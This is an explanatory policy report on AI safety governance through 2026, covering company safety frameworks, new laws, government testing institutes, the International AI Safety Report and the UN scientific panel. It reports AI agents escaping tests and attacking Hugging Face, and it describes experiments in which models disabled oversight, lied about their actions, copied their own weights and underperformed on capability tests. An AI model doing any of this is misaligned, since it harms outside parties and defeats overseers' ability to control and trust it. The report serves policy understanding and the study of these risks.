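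OpenAI's own policy better explains some of the pauses. Under its framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs strong safeguards during development, whether or not the company intends to release it. On 7 August OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached this level and stopped the work that lacked those safeguards. The threshold did not prevent a release, however. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyber skills, and two days later it began giving customers access to a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. This is consistent with the Seoul text if the safeguards reduce the risk enough, a judgment the text leaves to OpenAI.

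The two-week pause in August and the wider one in September look different because both came after agents had already escaped their test environments. Those incidents were probably the main reason for the pauses. A company whose agents attack outsiders during training has to fix the problem to protect its own security and limit its legal liability, whether or not it has a safety framework.

Outside pressure made it riskier for the companies to carry on and gave them good reason to stop before they were forced to. The US government had shown in June that it was willing to take a company's best models off the market. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, was investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September. Some people doubt the companies' motives.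 When Dario Amodei called for slower development in September, *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (2026), an editorial in The Korea Times, mentioned sceptics who thought a slowdown would give companies time to raise money.

The pauses also bear on Anthropic's argument that it isn't viable for any company to stop alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most valuable work without waiting for an agreement, so companies can evidently manage short, targeted pauses. Slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two, as Amodei had in mind, would probably set a company back much more, and no company has tried it.

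Companies have held models back in practice while making weaker promises to do so. Four of the leading signatories have qualified or dropped the promise to halt, so what they do in the next emergency will depend more on their own judgement at the time.

### Where law has taken over

On the day the companies made their commitments, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Britain still has no law making such commitments mandatory, but the European Union, California and New York have since turned parts of the Seoul commitments into legal duties.

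The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the law. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Mistral never published a framework of this kind for the governments at Seoul, but may now have to give one to regulators because it signed the code.

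The Seoul commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them. A California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

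Incident reporting has changed more. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The laws now set deadlines:

- *EU code of practice*: between 2 and 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is, with a final report within 60 days of resolving it.
- *California*: 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
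- *New York*: 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same kind of emergency. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Hugging Face attack shows that these duties have gaps. California and New York define a critical safety incident in four ways. Two require a death or injury, after either a theft of model weights or a loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack, and the agents were taking part in a test, although it was not designed to make them attack a real company. A lawyer could argue either way about whether 700 agents breaking into another company's systems would count as a critical safety incident.

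The laws also let the companies decide much of what they promise. California requires a developer to describe its thresholds and obey its own framework, but the developer sets the thresholds. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, since only a company that has made a firm promise can be fined for breaking it. Anthropic already keeps a separate compliance framework for the Californian and European rules, which it published in December 2025, two months before it removed the pledge to pause from its voluntary policy. By July 2026 it had revised the voluntary policy four more times, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

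## Government testing institutes and their network

When a company judges its own model against its own threshold, outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. At Bletchley Park, governments planned to partly remedy this by testing the models themselves. Britain and the United States have since built the two best-known testing institutes, and both have examined models before their public release. Neither institute can make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

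### What the Bletchley testing agreement required

Ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies joined the agreement on 2 November 2023. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten countries endorsed the leaders' texts in Seoul six months later. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

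In the text the UK government published, participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments planned to invest in their testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances". They also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. All participants agreed that developers are also responsible for testing their models. But no company committed to giving any government a model, and the participants set no deadline or minimum period of access.

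Rishi Sunak described the agreement more boldly. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called it "historic" and said the companies had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave his taskforce. The word "deepen" does not appear in the agreed text, so it created no obligation.

It was also unclear what access the companies would be deepening. In June 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). A company could meet the literal terms of that promise by letting the taskforce use a finished model shortly before its customers could. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* describes a firmer commitment by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, made shortly before the summit,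 to let the British institute evaluate their latest models before release. The exact terms never seem to have become public.

The agreement also gave Britain a weaker claim to test models than Sunak implied. Each government was to ensure that outsiders evaluated the models developed in its country, and to work with other governments "as appropriate". Since American companies develop most of the leading models, this task fell mainly to the US government.

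### The complaints about access

In 2024 critics accused OpenAI, Anthropic and others of breaking a promise to give the British institute access to their models before release. The accusation was hard to prove because nobody could point to a published text in which the companies had made that promise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

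He had a point, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before they release it. Results from testing an early version may not apply to the product, and testers who get the final version may have only a few days. But a company controls its release date and could allow more time, at the risk of letting a competitor launch first.

The case of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is better documented. Google released the model in March 2025 without publishing details of its safety testing, and Time magazine confirmed that Google DeepMind had not given the British institute access before the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its international pledges. Hersey (2025) noted in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that no rulebook requires developers to share their models, but they made very public voluntary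 commitments in 2024.

Access has since become more common. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the American institute. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024 and had renegotiated their terms, so all five major American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with the British institute, as Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported. Companies therefore give more access than they promised in writing at Bletchley, but they can withdraw it. Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from the British institute in September 2026.

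### The British and American institutes compared

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, from the Frontier AI Taskforce | Announced in November 2023 |
| Names | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute since February 2025 | US AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026 |
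| Place in government | Directorate of a ministry | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
| Mandate | Research on the abilities and effects of advanced AI, and on ways to reduce its risks | Testing for national security risks, voluntary standards, assessment of foreign models, support for American AI abroad |
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million from Congress, plus a loan |
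| Staff | More than three times as many as the American institute | A small team with strong technical skills |
| Power to demand a model or stop a release | None | None |
| Publication of test reports | Continues | Stopped in June 2026 |

Reports of the American institute's budget differ because they count different things. Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for the institute in the 2026 fiscal year, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Members of the House of Representatives gave the same figure in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan that the institute is spending over two years. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), NIST's own budget office puts the institute's base at $11 million. The official figure for what Congress provided is $10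 million, but the institute can probably spend closer to $15 million this year.

Comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two reports roughly agree on the British budget.

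Mint's *AI oversight* puts that budget at about £66 million a year and calls the British institute the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. In October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, which is nearly two years of its current budget.

Donald Trump's officials asked Congress to raise the American institute's small budget from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year, while cutting NIST as a whole. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources". The committee had already approved a bill that would write the institute into law and give it $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported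 that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute will need closer to $100 million.

### What the new names changed

When Peter Kyle renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, his department said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its other work seems to have continued much as before. It still describes its purpose as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. Persuasion is not an obvious part of national security, so the institute evidently interprets its new name broadly.

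The American change of June 2025 went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The institute kept its voluntary agreements with companies and continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the institute's assigned tasks, including looking for hidden "backdoors" in rival countries' models. The institute was also told to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

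That last task is strange for a testing laboratory, because its scientists are supposed to find out whether American models are dangerous while colleagues in the same small office argue against foreign rules for those models. In March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas for the institute (NIST, 2026). Three are about the adoption of American AI or competition with China, and two are about keeping American AI secure.

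The name change to CAISSI in autumn 2026 had very little effect by itself. It followed Trump's "Super Intelligence" order, which for now defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The order also does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

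The institute's leadership has changed much more than its testing. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been running the institute. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

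Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen, and the institute did have little influence when it was further from the president. But it no longer publishes its reports, although publishing them would be the simplest way to show that nobody had changed them.

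### How a test before release works

Testing begins with an agreement on access to the model. The agreements the American institute signed in May 2026 allow it to evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings. EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reproduces the official announcement, which reports more than 40 completed evaluations.

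The developer then provides the model, often in a version with some or all of its safeguards removed. A normal version might refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers would learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. They need the unprotected version to measure the model's abilities. They also test the protected version, because they need to measure how hard its safeguards are to defeat.

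Next, the testers give the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. They have to repeat each task because a model can fail at one attempt and succeed at the next. If it succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all of *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, testers who make 50 attempts have about a 60% chance of seeing only failures, and they would then probably conclude that the model cannot do the task. With 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. A criminal can keep trying for months, so testers who get a model only a few days before its release may miss a dangerous capability.

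The testers report their findings to the developer, which can fix problems before release and may publish some of the findings in its model card. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that the American one found. The American institute may have reported some privately.

A British study from 2026 shows how testers turn raw results into findings a minister can use. The institute tested the cyber skills of leading models that were already available, both open-weight models and closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

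When testers find a dangerous capability in a new closed model, governments may have only four to seven months to fix weaknesses before criminals can get the same capability without any company's safeguards.

The shorter gap does not necessarily mean that open models have caught up in ability. The institute had also estimated how fast the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was growing. If that length doubles every *T* months, a model that is *L* months behind can complete tasks shorter by a factor of

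2^(*L*/*T*).

With the older doubling time of eight months, a gap of six to ten months puts open models behind by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4. With a doubling time of five months, a gap of four to seven months puts them behind by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.6. By this rough calculation, open models are about as far behind in ability as they were in 2025, but defenders have less time to prepare.

### What an institute can do about a bad result

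An institute that finds a serious problem can tell the developer, warn its own government and, if ministers allow it, publish the result, but it cannot order the developer to do anything.

The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows that tests may have little influence even when a government acts. The American institute appears to have tested the model days before the Commerce Department took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Transformer reports that these evaluations had little effect on the decision. The outcome depended on a struggle among Trump's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, several of whom cared more about the industry's interests than about any test.

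The British institute has more influence over its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But even ministers who accept its advice have no legal power to stop a model's release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

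The US public also knows less about the tests than before. In June 2026 the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not released the document or disclosed what measures testers would use or when companies would start. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a test was demanding or whether a model did badly on it.

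Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, have drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the institute would license independent auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations, so they would still decide whether to release a model.

### From a partnership of two to a network

At Bletchley, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said that the American and British institutes would work together "in lockstep". In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding to share research and testing. Later that year, the institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The memorandum was still in place in July 2026, although according to Transformer the British institute had been better at the work described in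 the agreement.

The wider network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent. Its members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, in the last months of Joe Biden's presidency, and have since renamed it. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Unlike the Bletchley testing agreement, the network included Kenya but did not include Germany or Italy as separate members. China had not joined the agreement or the network.

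For their first joint test, members chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that any institute could run without asking a company for access. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts that were not in a document it was given. The main purpose was to learn how to get comparable results when different countries test the same model, and none of the tests measured a dangerous ability.

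This is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt would report a success rate of 10%, while one that allows ten independent attempts would report 65%, because

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Both reports would be right, but a minister comparing them might think the model had changed. Testers can also get different scores by wording the instructions differently or giving the model better tools. Unless governments agree on such details, a shared risk threshold of the kind ministers promised in Seoul would mean something different in each country.

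Later joint tests covered AI agents and a wider range of languages. In the language tests, members found that the strength of a model's safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that AI models did not always grade the answers as reliably as people did. Such language tests are useful for Kenya or Singapore, whose citizens may use a model in languages that its American developer hardly tested.

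The joint tests cover only part of the Bletchley plan, in which governments intended to share evaluation results with countries where a frontier model would be deployed. A country can learn good methods from testing a public model but may still know nothing about models that have not been released. For information about those models, most members depend on the British and American institutes, which have the best access but must protect the companies' secrets.

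### Whether the United States has withdrawn

The United States continues to test AI models, but the purpose has changed. Its institute has agreements with more American developers than it had under Biden, and the administration wants to more than double the institute's budget. In 2023 Raimondo hoped that the institutes would lead to "policy alignment across the globe". The American institute now has instructions to resist foreign regulation and, according to MeriTalk, to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards".

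These instructions do not rule out cooperation on how to measure a model. American companies would save time and money if one test satisfied ten governments, and American officials would probably welcome a common method if it was their own. Those officials have less reason to share results that another government could use to restrict an American product.

Britain still benefits from working with Washington. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that British scientists were evaluating the latest generation of advanced models. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), this followed work with leading developers "and the US Government". Four months earlier, the US government had refused to exempt Britain from its ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models. The other members of the network have smaller institutes and less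 to offer in return, so they will probably find access harder to get.

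## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley Park, is a shared account of what scientists have found out about AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, leads it. Governments without their own testing institutes can use the report to learn about the science.

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the report's terms. Bengio's group would summarise the best existing research on frontier AI and publish before the next summit, without recommending policy or regulation. Governments would nominate advisers, and Britain would provide the secretariat. In a speech published by the UK government (2023), Rishi Sunak said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the idea.

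Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas scientists decide the wording of the International AI Safety Report themselves. Diplomats therefore cannot weaken the report's findings, but no government has committed itself to those findings by approving them.

### Who writes the report and how they record disagreement

More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Bengio, two lead writers and the heads of the chapters. Outside specialists read early drafts. Senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and the advisers nominated by governments then commented on a full draft. The writers made the changes they thought appropriate. The secretariat has staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, a research institute in Quebec to which Bengio belongs.

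Companies had a smaller part at first. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that he had excluded input from the private sector to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the advisory panel worked for Sony. By 2026 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies know more than anyone about their own models, but they have a commercial interest in how the report describes the risks.

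The interim edition sought consensus with its advisers and let any who still disagreed add a note. Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on the effects of AI on education and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

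The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no such section. The report instead describes disagreements among experts in the text, usually without saying which nominee holds which view. Contributors with differing views include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have argued that AI is a "normal technology", and Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that it could threaten humanity's survival.

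### The editions and the governments behind them

| Edition | Date | Summit that followed | Who nominated advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul | 30 countries, EU, UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | Paris | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD |
| Two short updates | October and November 2025 | – | – |
| Second full report | February 2026 | New Delhi | 29 countries, EU, UN, OECD |

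Bengio's group kept the promise made at Bletchley and met both of its deadlines. The interim report came out before the Seoul summit, and the final version, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out the month before the Paris deadline. The series has continued beyond the single report that Britain commissioned.

The updates were meant to keep pace with the technology. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the writers argued in October 2025 that the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

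The report's scope has also narrowed. In 2024 Bengio said the next edition would cover AI's environmental impact in more detail, and he hoped it would do the same for unequal access to AI. But the second full report covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 report included. This moved the report further from what Seoighe had asked for and closer to the British agenda of 2023, while the summits were moving away from that agenda.

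The United States is missing from the 2026 list. Its 2024 nominee was a Commerce Department official. Bengio confirmed that the American government commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 report but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so the reason is unknown.

The practical loss was small. Each edition includes a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so a government could back it without agreeing with it. Scientists at American universities still helped write the 2026 report, and American companies still reviewed it.

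The American decision may have had more to do with the report's subject than with a general dislike of international agreements. Later that month the administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which far more countries support but which does not contain the word "risk". Michael Kratsios's complaint in New Delhi about fearful international forums fits this explanation, though he was not discussing the report.

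### How the account of loss of control changed

Loss of control is a good test of the report because experts disagree widely about it and the evidence has changed quickly. The table compares two editions of the report with a brief that a new UN scientific panel published after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | Second full report, February 2026 | UN panel's brief, September 2026 |
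|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "loss of control" | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system |
| Systems of the time | No significant risk | Early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a dangerous level | No assurance that people can reliably control them |
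| Main new evidence | Mathematical models and a few case studies | Laboratory experiments | An attack on a real company |

In 2024 much of the evidence about loss of control was theoretical. Mathematicians had shown that many idealised agents would resist being switched off and would gather resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. But in most of these models, the agent's goal was chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals of real systems. The report therefore considered the results only weak support for the concern. It also pointed out that permanently losing control of a system need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

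By 2026 researchers had seen some of this behaviour in experiments. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of their actions. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. Other models did worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. Such a model could pass a safety test it should fail, which is a problem for every government that relies on testing before release.

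The International AI Safety Report 2026 still concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. Models usually failed in basic ways or were caught, and they lost track of long tasks. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers to run copies of themselves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives a clearer account of why experts disagree. Three things would have to come together: AI systems with the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. If the three together are enough, the probability of losing control is

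*P* = *a* × *t* × *e*,

where *a* is the probability that the abilities develop, *t* the probability that systems with those abilities have the tendency, and *e* the probability that people then deploy them where they can do harm. An expert who puts each at 50% gets a total of 12.5%, while one who puts each at 10% gets 0.1%. (These figures are invented.) The first expert's answer is 125 times the second's, although their estimates of each part differ only by a factor of five.

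In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, considered the same three conditions in light of the Hugging Face attack. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said all three had come together in "a real system, not a laboratory". The panel added that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

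Part of the change since February comes from the panel's wider definition of loss of control. OpenAI contained its agents, so the attack was not a loss of control under the February report's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, but it could count under the panel's. The rest of the change comes from new evidence. The February report used research published before December 2025 and cited an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the length would have doubled once more by the attack in July.

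### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The resolution passed by consensus, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*. The panel has 40 members from all regions, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them.

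That appointment is normally a formality, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the UN. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia (Newsday). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

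| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | British commission, with the support of the governments at Bletchley | General Assembly resolution |
| Who chooses the scientists | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints |
| Who receives its work | Governments at the summits, and the public | All UN members, including through the Global Dialogue |
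| Scope | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI in general |
| United States in 2026 | Did not back the report | Voted against the members |

The panel has a stronger claim to represent the world, because every UN member can vote on its membership, but it also has to satisfy governments that want different things from it. China asked it to treat capacity-building in poorer countries as a core issue. Britain asked its members to publish rules for how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, as the International AI Safety Report had done. That report is easier to run, but it depends heavily on one government, which hosts much of its secretariat and owns its copyright.

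The panel released its first, preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the Global Dialogue met in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and a UN nominee sits on the Bletchley report's advisory panel.

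Bengio's group narrowed its 2026 report partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. Seven months later, the panel devoted its first short brief to loss of control, a central subject of that report. Some duplication may be useful, since a conclusion is more convincing when two groups reach it. But Bengio leads both groups, so governments cannot treat them as fully independent.

### What governments have done with the findings

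The report was most clearly useful at Seoul. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, expected the interim version to play a "substantial role" in the discussions there, according to the UK government. The ministers' statement expressed concern about models that deceive people or copy themselves, both of which the interim report had discussed. This overlap suggests that the report influenced the statement but does not prove it, because British officials were closely involved in both texts and could have drawn on the same research directly.

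The report was less prominent at later summits. The organisers in Paris gave it only a back room. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote a foreword to the 2026 report in which he called safety and security "critical priorities" and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But two weeks after the report came out, his government hosted a summit whose declaration left out both safety and thresholds.

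The complaint that governments accept the findings without acting on them is therefore fair, at least for the summits. Bengio came close to making it in February, when he told Transformer that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". The complaint applies less well to the European Union, California and New York, whose rules on safety frameworks and incident reports cover practices that the report examines. How much the report itself influenced lawmakers is harder to judge, because many of its contributors also publish and advise elsewhere.

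The ban on recommendations makes inaction easier. In its section on loss of control, for instance, the 2026 report leaves policymakers to decide whether there should be rules about what AI systems may access. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong measures and those that wait may leave people unprotected. The description is fair, but a minister can justify waiting by quoting only the risk of acting early. Without the ban, though, governments as far apart as China and the United States would probably not have both backed the first two editions. The interim report had already come close to making a recommendation when it concluded that the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need" to put resources into addressing the risks.

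Bengio makes his own recommendations outside the report. Speaking as a researcher, he has argued that an international agreement is in every country's interest, as it was with nuclear weapons. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, urged governments to act at once and said that AI companies admitted the risk of catastrophe but offered "no convincing technical solutions". He is entitled to campaign, and he knows the evidence better than most campaigners. But a government that dislikes his conclusions could use his campaign as a reason to distrust the report.
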